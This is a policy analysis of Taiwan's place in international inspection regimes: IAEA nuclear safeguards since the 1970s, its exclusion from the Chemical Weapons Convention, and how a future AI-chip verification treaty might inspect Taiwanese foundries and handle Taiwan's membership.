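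In *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Ion Voicu*, Popescu (1972) reported from a conversation with an IAEA official that Eklund's final position was that he would feel obliged to inspect that autumn unless the Board or the General Conference cancelled the agreements. Neither body cancelled them. A telegram of 19 October in the Wilson Center Digital Archive gives 23 to 25 October as the dates of the visit and Canada's request as the main reason for it.

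According to a telegram of 29 November in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, an IAEA official told the Romanians that inspectors had found "nothing worrying" at the unfinished reactor. But he warned that within two or three years it could give Taiwan 10 to 15 kilograms of plutonium a year. The IAEA assumes 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb.

Canada, which had sold the reactor to Taipei before recognising the PRC in 1970, tried to get Beijing's tacit approval for further inspections. A Canadian diplomat said his government would argue that the inspections served the security of the whole region, including the PRC. Beijing told the Canadians that it rejected further inspections in Taiwan and any future contact between Taiwan and the IAEA, according to *Telegram from the Romanian Embassy in Vienna to Deputy Minister Nicolae Ecobescu* (Aninoiu, 1972).

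Beijing did little to enforce this refusal. It had not taken up China's seat, and the IAEA secretariat doubted that ending the inspections would persuade it to do so. The Romanian embassy had considered raising the matter at the Board's December meeting, but advised against doing so unless Beijing asked. The inspections could therefore continue without a new vote, since only stopping them required a Board decision. By contrast, Taiwan later needed a new invitation every year to attend the World Health Assembly.

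### "Taiwan, China"

The PRC joined the IAEA on 1 January 1984, according to IAEA (2026) treaty records. By then the agency had been inspecting Taiwan under the two agreements for more than a decade, and it has continued for the more than forty years since. Beijing did not accept Taipei's right to make such commitments, however, and when it joined the NPT in 1992, it declared Taipei's signature and ratification of the treaty illegal and void.

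The IAEA deals with the dispute over Taiwan's status partly through its choice of words. In a note to its *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024), the agency says that under a Board decision its relations with "the authorities in Taiwan, China" are "non-governmental". It has changed how it writes about Taiwan elsewhere but not in the trilateral agreement, which is still in force and refers throughout to "the Government of the Republic of China".

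Taiwan appears in the footnotes of IAEA documents. The IAEA's *Conclusion of Safeguards Agreements, Additional Protocols and Small Quantities Protocols* (2023) has a row for each state, and a note to a column heading adds that the agency applies safeguards "for Taiwan, China" under two agreements. The note gives the agreements' dates and document numbers but not their signatories. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counts 191 states with safeguards agreements in force, with the footnote "And Taiwan, China". The IAEA publishes its findings in an annual safeguards statement, and the one for 2021 has the same footnote. Another footnote in the 2025 document says that the agency's wording implies no opinion on the legal status of any country or territory.

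The name "Taiwan, China" comes close to Beijing's position, although it leaves out the "Province of" that UN lawyers prefer. Taipei objects to the name but cooperates with the inspections. In those inspections, the IAEA treats Taiwan as separate from the PRC. Beijing's safeguards agreement, in force since 1989, is the voluntary kind that states with nuclear weapons sign, and it lets the IAEA inspect only the facilities that the government offers. If the IAEA had applied this agreement to Taiwan as part of China, it would have lost most of its powers there.

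Like the IAEA, the United States no longer deals with Taipei officially as a government. It broke off diplomatic relations in 1979 and now deals with Taiwan through the American Institute in Taiwan, a nominally private body. According to the institute's *AIT-TECRO Agreements*, it generally enters into, performs and enforces American agreements relating to Taiwan. A new nuclear cooperation agreement between the institute and its Taiwanese counterpart took effect in 2014. The trilateral agreement allowed for such a replacement, so the safeguards did not lapse with the older cooperation agreement.

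### The weapons programme

While the IAEA was inspecting the Canadian reactor, Taiwan was trying to acquire the means to build a nuclear bomb. Most public information about this effort comes from declassified American records and the recollections of people involved, and some details are still disputed.

Chiang Kai-shek's government took up the idea of building a nuclear weapon after the PRC tested its first in October 1964. An early plan included a heavy-water reactor and a reprocessing plant, which chemically separates plutonium from spent fuel. The government's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research later obtained the reactor from Canada. In its May 1974 nuclear test, India used plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor of the same type. That year, US intelligence judged that Taipei was running its nuclear programme with a weapon in mind and could build one in about five years.

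The reactor was of little use for weapons without reprocessing, so American diplomats discouraged European suppliers from selling Taiwan a reprocessing plant, but the institute built a small reprocessing laboratory itself. In 1976 IAEA inspectors raised questions about how the institute was handling the reactor's spent fuel, and the *Washington Post* reported that Taiwan was secretly reprocessing it. That September Premier Chiang Ching-kuo, Chiang Kai-shek's son, promised Washington that Taiwan would not reprocess spent fuel.

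American experts who visited the institute a few months later were not reassured. In 1977 the United States pressed Taiwan to shut down the reactor for a time, dismantle the reprocessing laboratory and give up the plutonium it held. A further dispute in 1978 over signs of work on uranium enrichment ended with another written promise. Taiwan could not easily refuse these demands because it relied on the United States for arms, protection, and the equipment and fuel for the nuclear power stations it was building.

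The institute resumed sensitive work in the 1980s. American officials knew this largely because its deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, was working for the CIA. In January 1988 the CIA brought him to the United States. President Chiang Ching-kuo died the same month, and American officials quickly took their demands to his successor, Lee Teng-hui. Lee agreed to close the reactor permanently and end the plutonium work. Taiwan's leaders had always said that they could build nuclear weapons but did not intend to, and how close they came is uncertain.

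The IAEA's inspections helped draw attention to the spent fuel in the 1970s. They probably also made it harder to remove large amounts of fuel from the reactor unnoticed. But a human source, rather than an inspector, revealed the work of the 1980s.

This is partly because the agreements gave the IAEA rights only over listed items and the places that held them. Inspectors had no general right to search for facilities that Taipei had not declared. The Board never found Taiwan in breach of its agreements, so the formal penalties never applied. American pressure stopped the programme twice. The United States could apply that pressure without proving a violation to the Board or seeking Beijing's vote.

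### The Additional Protocol and inspections today

The IAEA had a worse failure of the same kind in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large secret weapons programme there, even though they had been visiting Iraq's declared facilities for years. Member states responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, a standard supplement to safeguards agreements. It gives inspectors more information about a country's nuclear activities and access to more places, including some where the government has declared no nuclear material.

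Taiwan accepted these measures in 1998. A state normally signs its own protocol after the Board approves it, but Taiwan's signature would have raised the question of who was signing and in what name. Its nuclear regulator and the IAEA exchanged letters instead, as the Nuclear Safety Commission's *IAEA* (2025) explains. The commission notes that Taiwan agreed to the measures much earlier than most IAEA members. The IAEA's records support this, since only five of the states on its current list had a protocol in force by the end of 1998. The PRC's took effect in 2002 and the United States' in 2009.

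The exchange of letters is probably the most useful part of the precedent for expanding inspections in Taiwan today. It gave inspectors considerably more access than they had before, at a time when the PRC had been a member of the IAEA for 14 years. However, it added to an agreement already in force, and a new agency would not have one.

Taiwan and the IAEA are now in routine contact. Since 1995, Taiwan's nuclear regulator has stationed a nuclear expert at Taipei's unofficial mission in Austria to work with the agency. The two cooperate on scheduled and unannounced inspections, additional "transparency visits" and controls on sensitive high-technology goods.

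The inspectors' workload is modest. They spent 68 person-days (days worked per inspector, added together) on inspections in the first half of 2025, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission's *Nuclear Safeguards Implementation in Taiwan* (2025). The report's table lists at least 19 visits between late March and the end of June. On some visits, inspectors verified the full inventory of nuclear material at a reactor. On others, they followed spent fuel into dry storage or maintained equipment. Two visits appear to have been unannounced. The largest entry is ten person-days of technical work at the third nuclear power station in June.

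IAEA inspectors still visit Taiwan, although it no longer generates nuclear power. Its last operating reactor shut down on 17 May 2025, and an inspector was at the station the next day. By early 2026 all three of Taiwan's nuclear power stations were in the decommissioning phase, according to the Nuclear Safety Commission, but their spent fuel contains plutonium and still needs safeguards. On 2 May 2025, inspectors also spent two person-days checking the design of the Taiwan Research Reactor, which Canada supplied. Taiwan closed that reactor in 1988 and is still dismantling it, according to the commission.

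### Why the arrangement has lasted

Both agreements predate the Board's decision of December 1971, so the secretariat could present inspections as carrying out an existing duty. After that date, the Board would have had to approve any new agreement with a government it no longer recognised as China's, and from 1984 Beijing would have been present to oppose it.

The inspections had force because Taiwan accepted safeguards as a condition of receiving American nuclear equipment and fuel. Washington could also reclaim its own inspection rights if the IAEA had to leave. Beijing could have pushed the IAEA out of Taiwan, but American inspectors might then have replaced it, which would have been little or no better for Beijing.

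Beijing also had its own reasons to want inspectors in Taiwan. A nuclear-armed Taiwan would be much harder to coerce or invade, and the Pentagon's annual reports on China's military list Taiwan's acquisition of nuclear weapons among the circumstances in which Beijing has indicated it might use force. Canada made this argument in 1972, and Beijing rejected it. Beijing's later tolerance of the inspections suggests that it came to hold a view like Canada's, but the public record does not explain its reasons. It may instead have been satisfied with the words "Taiwan, China" and "non-governmental", or seen no point in fighting Washington over an arrangement that was already working.

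### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Taiwan's position under the Chemical Weapons Convention is very different from its position with the IAEA. The convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, bans chemical weapons. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit chemical plants in member states to check that the plants are not making such weapons. Only states can join the convention, by depositing documents with the UN Secretary-General, whose office rejected Taiwan's ratification of the women's rights convention in 2007.

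Taiwan has a large chemical industry but is not a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW therefore has no right to inspect its plants, and no separate agreement provides for inspections as INFCIRC/158 does for nuclear facilities. Taipei says it follows the convention's rules voluntarily, but the OPCW has no inspectors in Taiwan to confirm this.

Taiwan still feels the effects of the convention through trade. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how much legitimate use they have:

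| Chemicals | Examples | Exports from members to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Banned |
| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and dyes and to make mustard gas | Banned since April 2000, apart from some dilute mixtures |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, phosphorus oxychloride | Allowed with an end-use certificate from the recipient's government |

Some of these chemicals matter to the electronics industry. Manufacturers use phosphorus oxychloride, for example, to add phosphorus to silicon in solar cells and some semiconductors. A Taiwanese company can still import it, but the exporting country has to obtain an official assurance about the chemical's use from a government it probably does not recognise.

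The trade restrictions were partly meant to push reluctant governments into joining. They cannot do this with Taiwan, which is unable to join, so its companies lose business while the OPCW still has no access to Taiwan's plants.

Other countries have to rely on Taipei's own controls over sensitive goods, which have sometimes failed to stop transfers in time. The Nautilus Institute's *A Black Hole in the Global Nonproliferation Regime* describes several cases in which goods useful for weapons of mass destruction reached third parties from or through Taiwan. In one case, the authorities discovered in 2007 that a Taiwanese trading company had carried out 14 transactions in 2006 and 2007.

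Beijing presumably does not want Taiwan to have chemical weapons any more than nuclear ones, but that was not enough to produce chemical inspections. There was no chemical agreement from before 1971 that officials could keep applying, and no supplier like the United States that had made inspection a condition of sale.

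## What would inspectors need to do at a Taiwanese foundry?

An AI agency's inspectors would have to account for every AI chip that leaves plants able to make tens of thousands of them a day, whereas IAEA inspectors in Taiwan check spent fuel, seals and reactor designs at a few declared sites. No treaty body has tried to account for chips this way, so the detail comes from a small number of research papers.

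An early study, *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), adapted the methods of nuclear inspectors to AI chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) compared ten ways of detecting forbidden training runs and data centres, including inspections of chip plants. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examined how the American and Chinese governments could check on each other. The most complete proposal is a draft treaty with commentary that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards AI far more capable than humans as a threat to human survival. They concede that governments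 do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

The draft treaty would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs above 10^22 would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. An Executive Council would govern the treaty and oversee a technical body that coordinates the inspections. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto.

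These limits work only if the technical body knows where almost all AI chips are. The draft therefore requires monitoring from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly, until the chips reach a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors cannot monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

### Declared capacity

Under Baker's scheme, each government would first declare its AI chips and the machines that make them, with their locations, specifications and identifying numbers. Inspectors would then compare the declaration with what they find in the plant.

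Wasil and colleagues suggest two quick ways to check a plant's declared capacity, measuring its floor area and counting its lithography machines. Either would give inspectors an upper limit on output, and finding EUV machines would show that the plant can make the most advanced chips. These checks would expose a plant that claims to make far less than it could, but not a small amount of hidden production, because a plant can run below its limit for many innocent reasons.

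Baker gets further by listing the ways to cheat and matching each with several checks:

| Way to cheat | How inspectors could detect it |
|---|---|
| Declare the machines but under-report their output | Instruments on the machines or their power supply, records of materials bought, monitoring of the exits |
| Hide extra machines inside a declared plant | Searches of the plant, comparison of the building with its plans to find secret rooms, monitoring of equipment coming in |
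| Build a secret plant | Satellite images, suppliers' sales records, inspections of suspicious sites at short notice |
| Divert finished chips in transit or storage | Video surveillance, random checks that listed chips are where the records place them |

For Taiwan, under-reporting is probably the most serious of these risks. A secret leading-edge plant would need EUV machines from ASML, and ASML's sales records would show where the machines went. An operator could much more easily hide a few hundred wafers in the output of a plant that processes many thousands a month.

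### Counting chips at the exits

To catch under-reporting, Baker would station inspectors or instruments permanently at the plant's exits. The 1987 US-Soviet treaty on intermediate-range missiles had a similar arrangement. Inspectors could not enter former missile plants, but for up to 13 years they could wait outside and weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, and in some cases X-ray it.

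Chips are much harder to catch at a gate than missiles, because 200 wafers would fit in an ordinary car. Inspectors would also have to tell AI chips from other chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a chip's function is hard to tell from the outside, but argue that AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large high-speed memory and their specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. However, the memory is attached only at the packaging stage, so inspectors at the exit of a fabrication plant would need the plant's records, or a close look at the circuits, to identify AI wafers.

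The records would then have to show which buyer received each chip. Under the draft treaty, governments keep registers of the chips in every monitored cluster, with serial numbers where these exist, and update the registers at least every 90 days. Anyone moving AI chips must give two weeks' notice and wait for approval, and inspectors may watch the transfer. The technical body can demand a chain of custody, a record of who holds each chip at each step.

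### Sampling for agreed features

A treaty might also require AI chips to contain features such as a permanent identifier or a circuit that reports the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart describe a chip that proves its location by using a secret cryptographic key to answer signals from servers around the world. The time each answer takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. Anyone who extracted the key could fake the location, so inspectors would need to know that the foundry had built the key's protection correctly.

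Wasil and colleagues propose that inspectors examine a sample of chips for the required features, possibly partway through production. In Baker's procedure, inspectors pick identifying numbers at random and the company brings out the matching chips.

The sample can be small. Suppose a batch of *N* chips contains *M* that lack the required feature. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one of them, inspectors need to examine about

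*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *M*/*N*)

chips. If 10,000 out of a million chips are faulty in this way, 230 random checks give a 90 percent chance of finding one, and 459 checks give a 99 percent chance. For the whole world, Baker assumes a stock of 2.5 billion AI chips, far more than exist today, and a violation that needs 10,000 of them. Inspectors would then have to examine about 580,000 chips a year for a 90 percent chance of detection.

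However, sampling can't detect chips from unrecorded wafers, because inspectors draw the sample from chips that the company has declared. An agency would need both the sampling and the count.

The features are also not ready. Scher and Thiergart judge that most of the verification methods they survey still need years of research. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that on-chip controls able to withstand a capable government would take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until such controls exist, inspectors at a foundry could check little beyond identifiers and quantities.

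### What a one percent error would allow

A rough calculation for a hypothetical plant making chips about the size and speed of an H100 shows how accurate the count would have to be.

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres. That is equal to the area of about 87 chips of 814 square millimetres each, but many of those chips would run over the wafer's round edge. The usual correction for this leaves about 63 complete chips. If 80 percent work, each wafer yields about 50 good chips.

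Suppose the plant processes 20,000 such wafers a month and 200 of them, or 1 percent, go uncounted. Someone would then have about 10,000 unrecorded chips, enough for 625 clusters of the largest size that the draft treaty would leave unmonitored. The treaty rates an H100 at 989 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10^15. If training uses 40 percent of that speed, 10,000 chips perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second and reach the limit of 10^24 in 250,000 seconds, or just under three days.

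The result depends heavily on the treaty's limit on computation, which the draft deliberately sets low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about three times that much. The same hidden chips would need 29 days to reach a limit of 10^25 operations, which is about what the most powerful models used in 2024, according to Wasil and colleagues. A higher limit would therefore let inspectors tolerate a less accurate count, although hidden chips could accumulate from month to month.

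Even a perfect wafer count would not be enough, because the company could understate its yield. The plant's 20,000 wafers a month carry 1.26 million candidate chips. If the company reports a yield of 79 percent when the true figure is 80, the difference is 12,600 working chips a month, more than the 200 missing wafers would provide. Inspectors would therefore also have to track the chips that fail testing. Under the draft treaty, defective AI chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction. Applying that rule to the foundry's rejects could help, because it would require the company to hand over or destroy its scrap under supervision.

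Whoever took the unrecorded chips would still need high-speed memory and a place on an advanced packaging line. Scher and colleagues recommend monitoring both, so a cheat might have to falsify three sets of records that inspectors could compare. Once installed, 10,000 chips would draw around 10 megawatts. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre of that size, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 chips, so splitting the chips among ten sites would improve the chance of staying hidden.

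### Is it feasible?

Scher and colleagues conclude that monitoring existing chip production is "quite feasible" because so few companies are involved. They estimate that only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. China's domestic chip industry is the main exception they mention.

Baker's optimism is more conditional. Baker argues that if governments first develop inspection methods that protect private data and build a limited system in advance, the remaining difficulties would be ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. Baker roughly estimates that chip inspections could cost the world economy about three times as much in interrupted work as IAEA inspections do, or only 0.006 percent of world output. This estimate assumes that inspectors can verify a plant's output without stopping production, and Baker warns that costs could be much higher if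 they can't.

Wasil and colleagues are the most cautious about chip plants. They describe inspections there as invasive, expensive and a threat to intellectual property, and doubt that inspectors without highly specialised training would notice a violation. They believe that the necessary expertise exists, but that governments would first have to decide what standards inspectors should enforce. Scher and Thiergart are hopeful in general terms because physical access can often make up for immature technology, but only if governments grant it.

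All of this relies on an analogy with nuclear inspection, which is weakest on scale. Keeping one inspector on duty around the clock at each of three chip plants, in three shifts, would take more than 1,600 person-days in half a year, compared with the IAEA's 68 in Taiwan, and that excludes visits to packaging plants. An international agency could afford this, but it would mean a permanent foreign presence inside Taiwan's most important company, which is very different from occasional visits to closed reactors.

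### The cost to the company

TSMC would have good reasons to resist inspections. Instruments on its machines could record how long each step takes and how many chips fail, which a competitor could use to improve its own process. Wafer counts broken down by product would reveal how many chips each customer had ordered. Customers such as Nvidia and AMD own their designs and compete with each other, and an inspector examining half-finished chips might learn about a product before its release. The people best able to spot a false record in a leading-edge plant are also the best able to understand its secrets, and many of them will have worked for a rival.

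Inspections could also be expensive if they disrupt production. According to Baker, a full inventory at a large nuclear site can occupy up to ten inspectors for one to two weeks, and such inventories tend to require a shutdown. If inspections stopped the imaginary plant for two days a year, it would make about 67,000 fewer chips. At the H100's release price of about $34,000, those chips would have sold for $2.3 billion, although TSMC receives only part of that price.

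Besides inspections, the draft treaty would restrict research into better manufacturing processes and more efficient designs for AI chips, and it would let the Executive Council cap the number of AI chips produced each year. TSMC's business depends on offering a better process every few years, so these rules might hurt it more than inspections would. An agency with narrower aims could leave them out and still count chips.

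Managed access, in which inspectors see only what they need to check compliance, could reduce the exposure. At a foundry, sealed instruments could count wafers without revealing how the plant made them. Inspectors could stay at the exits and in a separate examination room, where staff would bring the chips chosen for sampling. Baker suggests a minimum storage period before shipping, so that the company could not claim that the chosen chips had just left. TSMC could also design new plants with inspection in mind, as the IAEA encourages nuclear companies to do.

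Inspectors would still have to visit the production floor at times to rule out hidden machines and confirm that the sealed instruments are measuring the whole flow of wafers. These visits could be rare, and the company could cover sensitive equipment and have its staff escort the inspectors. Without any visits, the agency would have to rely on the company's own description of its plant.

Confidentiality rules are the other protection. IAEA staff must keep commercial secrets and face criminal penalties for leaks, according to Scher and colleagues, whose draft also requires its technical body to protect such secrets. But another clause requires that body to pass everything it receives or generates, including monitoring data and inspection results, to the United States and China without filtering or withholding anything. China would therefore receive whatever inspectors recorded inside TSMC,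 including any details of the advanced chipmaking technology that American export controls are meant to keep from it. The United States would receive the same kind of information about China's chip plants. Taiwan would have no similar right to either set of information. Under such a rule, managed access could protect TSMC only by keeping its secrets out of the inspectors' records.

### What the proposals say about Taiwan

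These papers give Taiwan's status little attention, despite its dominant share of production. Wasil and colleagues do not mention Taiwan. They class plant inspections among the methods that need the consent of the nation concerned, but do not consider places where two governments claim the right to consent. Baker's plan for inspecting chip plants counts TSMC among the manufacturers with fewer than 20 modern plants each, but does not address Taiwan's status. The summary of Scher and Thiergart's report argues for securing the chip supply chain and for concentrating AI chips so that fewer governments have to take part, but does not name Taiwan as one of those governments.

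Scher and colleagues address the problem in two short passages of commentary. They note that Taiwan's position "complicates" their agreement and propose following the nuclear precedent, with an arrangement like the trilateral safeguards agreement or a declaration by Taiwan that it considers itself bound. They would encourage Taiwan to adhere to the AI agreement as it adheres to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty "without having signed it". The quoted phrase is mistaken, because Taipei did sign that treaty.

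The two cases also differ in timing. The trilateral agreement predates Beijing's membership of the IAEA, but under the draft AI treaty Beijing would have a veto from the first day, so any special arrangement for Taiwan would need its approval.

Without such an arrangement, the draft treaty's rules would cause problems for Taiwan's foundries. Only parties may run plants that make AI chips, and by default they must refuse to sell chipmaking equipment to non-parties. If Taiwan counted as a non-party, ASML could not normally supply TSMC with new machines, and TSMC would have no right under the treaty to make the chips that most of the world's AI runs on. If Taiwan counted as part of China's territory, TSMC could keep working, but Beijing would be the party responsible for plants it does not control.

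## Could Taiwan be a member, an observer or only an outside participant?

An international AI agency's founding treaty would determine whether Taiwan's foundries count as belonging to a party, a non-party or China, mostly through its clauses on members and observers. Drafters could write these clauses in several ways. The wording in this table is illustrative, but existing organisations use similar language.

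| Option | Possible wording | Who would decide on Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| States only | "Membership is open to any state." | The depositary (the government or official that receives each country's signed documents), or the members by vote |
| States and some other entities | "Membership is open to states and to customs territories with full control over the manufacture and export of AI chips." | The founding conference, or the members by a later vote |
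| Observers | "The Council may invite non-members to observe its meetings." | The Council |
| Experts and companies | "The technical body may consult independent experts and manufacturers of AI chips." | The technical body's staff |

### States only

Beijing chose a states-only clause for its own AI organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO in July 2025. At the Chinese government's invitation (Magliveras, 2026), 29 states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). The Chinese legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November (Xinhua, *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). By then WAICO had 38 founding members, and China was the first of them to ratify, according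 to the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (2026).

SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an analysis by a European standards project in China, describes WAICO's rules on members and observers. Any state may join. A Council makes the decisions and may grant observer status to non-member states and intergovernmental organisations. WAICO's priorities are training and technical cooperation, matching suppliers of AI with users, and supporting the UN's work on AI. None of these involves inspections, but the agreement is good evidence of the membership rules Beijing prefers when it can write them itself.

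Taiwan has no obvious place under these rules. Beijing does not regard it as a state, and none of the 37 members on SESEC's list has diplomatic relations with Taipei. Taiwan is not an intergovernmental organisation either, so it could not become an observer. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank has a route for non-sovereign applicants, but SESEC mentions none for WAICO. The Council may set up working groups, and Taiwanese experts might conceivably take part in them, but most likely as part of a Chinese delegation.

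The chair's statement at the July conference in Shanghai promised that WAICO would be "open to all countries", according to the BRICS Africa Channel. The phrase probably does not extend to Taiwan. "Countries" sounds a little looser than "states" in English, but the usual Chinese word, *guojia*, covers both.

Beijing could keep Taiwan out of WAICO without a veto. The Chinese government is the depositary of the agreement, according to Klerk.ru (2026), a Russian business news site. When Russia accepted the agreement in November, its government instructed the foreign ministry to notify Beijing, Vesti.ru (2026) reported. If Taipei tried to join, it would have to send its documents to a government that denies Taiwan is a state. Beijing could return them without the Council having to discuss the matter.

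An agency that included both China and the United States would probably choose a more neutral depositary, such as the UN Secretary-General, but this would not help Taiwan much. When a treaty is open to "all states", the Secretary-General follows the General Assembly's view of which territories count as states. Members could instead vote on each applicant, but Beijing could then veto Taiwan's application if it had that power, or rely on the many governments that accept its position.

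Taipei would accept the words "any state", because it considers itself one, but would object to how the depositary or the members applied them. More awkwardly for Taipei, the United States does not support Taiwan's membership in organisations that require statehood, and asks for "meaningful participation" instead. American negotiators could therefore probably accept a states-only clause if another part of the treaty dealt with Taiwan.

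Other AI bodies have done little better at including Taiwan. In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the entry rules of fifteen AI institutions and agreements shortly before WAICO's signing. They classed four as open to everyone: WAICO, the 2023 Chinese initiative behind it, UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, and the UN's new AI bodies, which they counted as one. They argue that WAICO will appeal to many governments because it requires only that members be sovereign states and does not test their political values. Taiwan, a democracy, could pass such a test, but it cannot meet the statehood requirement.

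The same study classes the Global Partnership on AI and the international network of AI safety institutes as bodies that select members by shared values. Taiwan was not a founding member of either, although both included the European Union, which is not a state. So a body that does not require statehood may still not invite Taiwan.

### States and some other entities

An AI treaty can admit a party that is not a state. The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is open to the EU by name (Council of Europe, 2024), and the EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). But China claims Taiwan as part of its territory, and no government makes such a claim about the EU, so the convention is useful to drafters mainly as an example of wording.

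The WTO's clause on separate customs territories is a closer model. It requires a member to have autonomy over its external trade. An AI agency could instead require autonomy over the manufacture and export of AI chips. Taipei would meet that test in practice, since it regulates the plants and licenses their exports. Beijing could accept the clause without conceding that Taiwan is a state, as it did at the WTO.

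If the agency copied the WTO's wording, Hong Kong and Macau could also apply, and Beijing might end up with three friendly votes to Taipei's one. Washington would probably object, because in 2020 it stopped treating Hong Kong as separate from mainland China for export controls. Drafters could avoid the problem by limiting the clause to territories that already make advanced AI chips, a category similar to "fishing entity". But Beijing could more easily recognise a category that fits only Taiwan as a special favour.

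Later admission by vote would be risky for Taiwan. One possible rule comes from a South Asian fisheries body, whose *Agreement on the Institutionalisation of the Bay of Bengal Programme* lets two-thirds of the members admit "any Government" that applies. The word "Government" is convenient because it avoids the question of whether the applicant is a state. But if all 193 UN members joined an AI agency with this rule, admission would take 129 votes. Only 65 members would be needed to block it, and 119 have endorsed the one-China principle. In an agency of eleven members, admission would take eight votes, and Beijing would need three allies to block it.

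Taiwan's best chance would therefore be to enter as a founding member, named in the treaty itself. The Bay of Bengal agreement again offers a model. Its original members are the governments invited to the meeting that adopted it, and an annex lists them. Under a similar clause, the dispute over Taiwan would begin with the invitations. Beijing could refuse to attend a conference that included Taipei, or attend and refuse to sign. Either threat would be powerful, because an AI agency without China would fail at much of its purpose.

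Beijing might also resist Taiwan's membership more strongly than it did at the WTO, because an AI agency would deal with systems that armies want, and its members might vote on how many chips each of them could make. None of the organizations where Taiwan is a full member limits military technology. Beijing could argue that only a sovereign government can make decisions about national security, even if a customs territory can set its own trade policy.

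Taipei has accepted the customs territory formula for more than twenty years and would probably do so again. It would be more likely to object to a name like "Taiwan, China", or to a clause that let Beijing sign on Taiwan's behalf. Washington would want the seat to carry real obligations, so that Taiwan's exports of AI chips came under the same rules as everyone else's.

### Observers

Observer status is easier for Beijing to accept than membership because observers do not vote, but it is also easier to refuse. At the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, for example, the Director General receives observer applications and the member states decide on them, according to WIPO's *Admission of Observers* (2026). WIPO also invites successful applicants to the committees and working groups that deal with their subject, which is better access than Taiwan had as an observer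 at the World Health Assembly.

The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity behind Wikipedia, was one of the applicants in 2026. China had blocked its applications in 2020 and 2021, objecting to an independent Wikimedia group in Taiwan. WIPO's members decide such matters by consensus, so China could block the applications without a formal veto. The case shows that Beijing's objections can extend to a foreign charity that does not claim to represent Taiwan.

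If an AI agency let its Council admit observers by majority vote, China alone could not block Taiwan, but it could still gather a majority against admitting it, as it does at the World Health Assembly. If the head of the agency issued the invitations, China could pressure that person each year.

A more durable arrangement would name Taiwan as a standing observer in the treaty and require a two-thirds vote to remove it. Beijing would then have to win a vote to end Taiwan's access, just as it would have needed a Board decision to stop the IAEA's inspections. But Beijing would have to accept this wording at the start, knowing how hard it would be to undo. It might agree if the treaty also stated that observer status implied nothing about sovereignty.

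Taipei would welcome a standing observer seat more than an annual invitation, but it would still have no vote on rules for its largest industry. Washington has backed observer status for Taiwan at the WHO and would probably do so here. It might worry more that an observer does not normally promise to limit production, keep records or admit inspectors. Those commitments matter more for verification than giving Taiwan a voice in the agency.

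### Experts and companies

An agency could avoid much of the argument over status by inviting people for their expertise. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI works this way. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call for applications, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.

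None of these rules excludes a Taiwanese scientist. But the UN Secretariat treats Taiwan as a province of China, so it would probably count a Taiwanese applicant as Chinese, competing with mainland applicants for the same two places. The Assembly's vote on the appointments is another obstacle, because Beijing can campaign there against a candidate and Taipei has no vote.

Chiang Tai-chin, who directs the Japan Center at a Taiwanese economic research institute, compared Taiwan's position with Japan's in a Taipei Times commentary. Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs Japan's AI Strategy Council, is one of the panel's 40 experts, whom the Secretary-General chose from nearly 2,700 applicants. Chiang argues that this lets Japan influence the debate early, while Taiwan remains a "rules taker". He expects the panel's work to affect trade, because large markets may adopt its classification of AI risks and shut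 out suppliers that do not meet the resulting standards. This overstates the panel's power, since it assesses evidence and cannot set rules, though its assessments could influence the governments that do.

The General Assembly also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in which governments meet with companies, researchers and civil society groups. Under UN rules, Taiwan cannot attend as a government, although Secretary-General António Guterres told the July conference in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). A Taiwanese company or university could in principle take part, but its staff might be refused entry, because UN guards in New York and Geneva have turned away visitors with Taiwanese passports.

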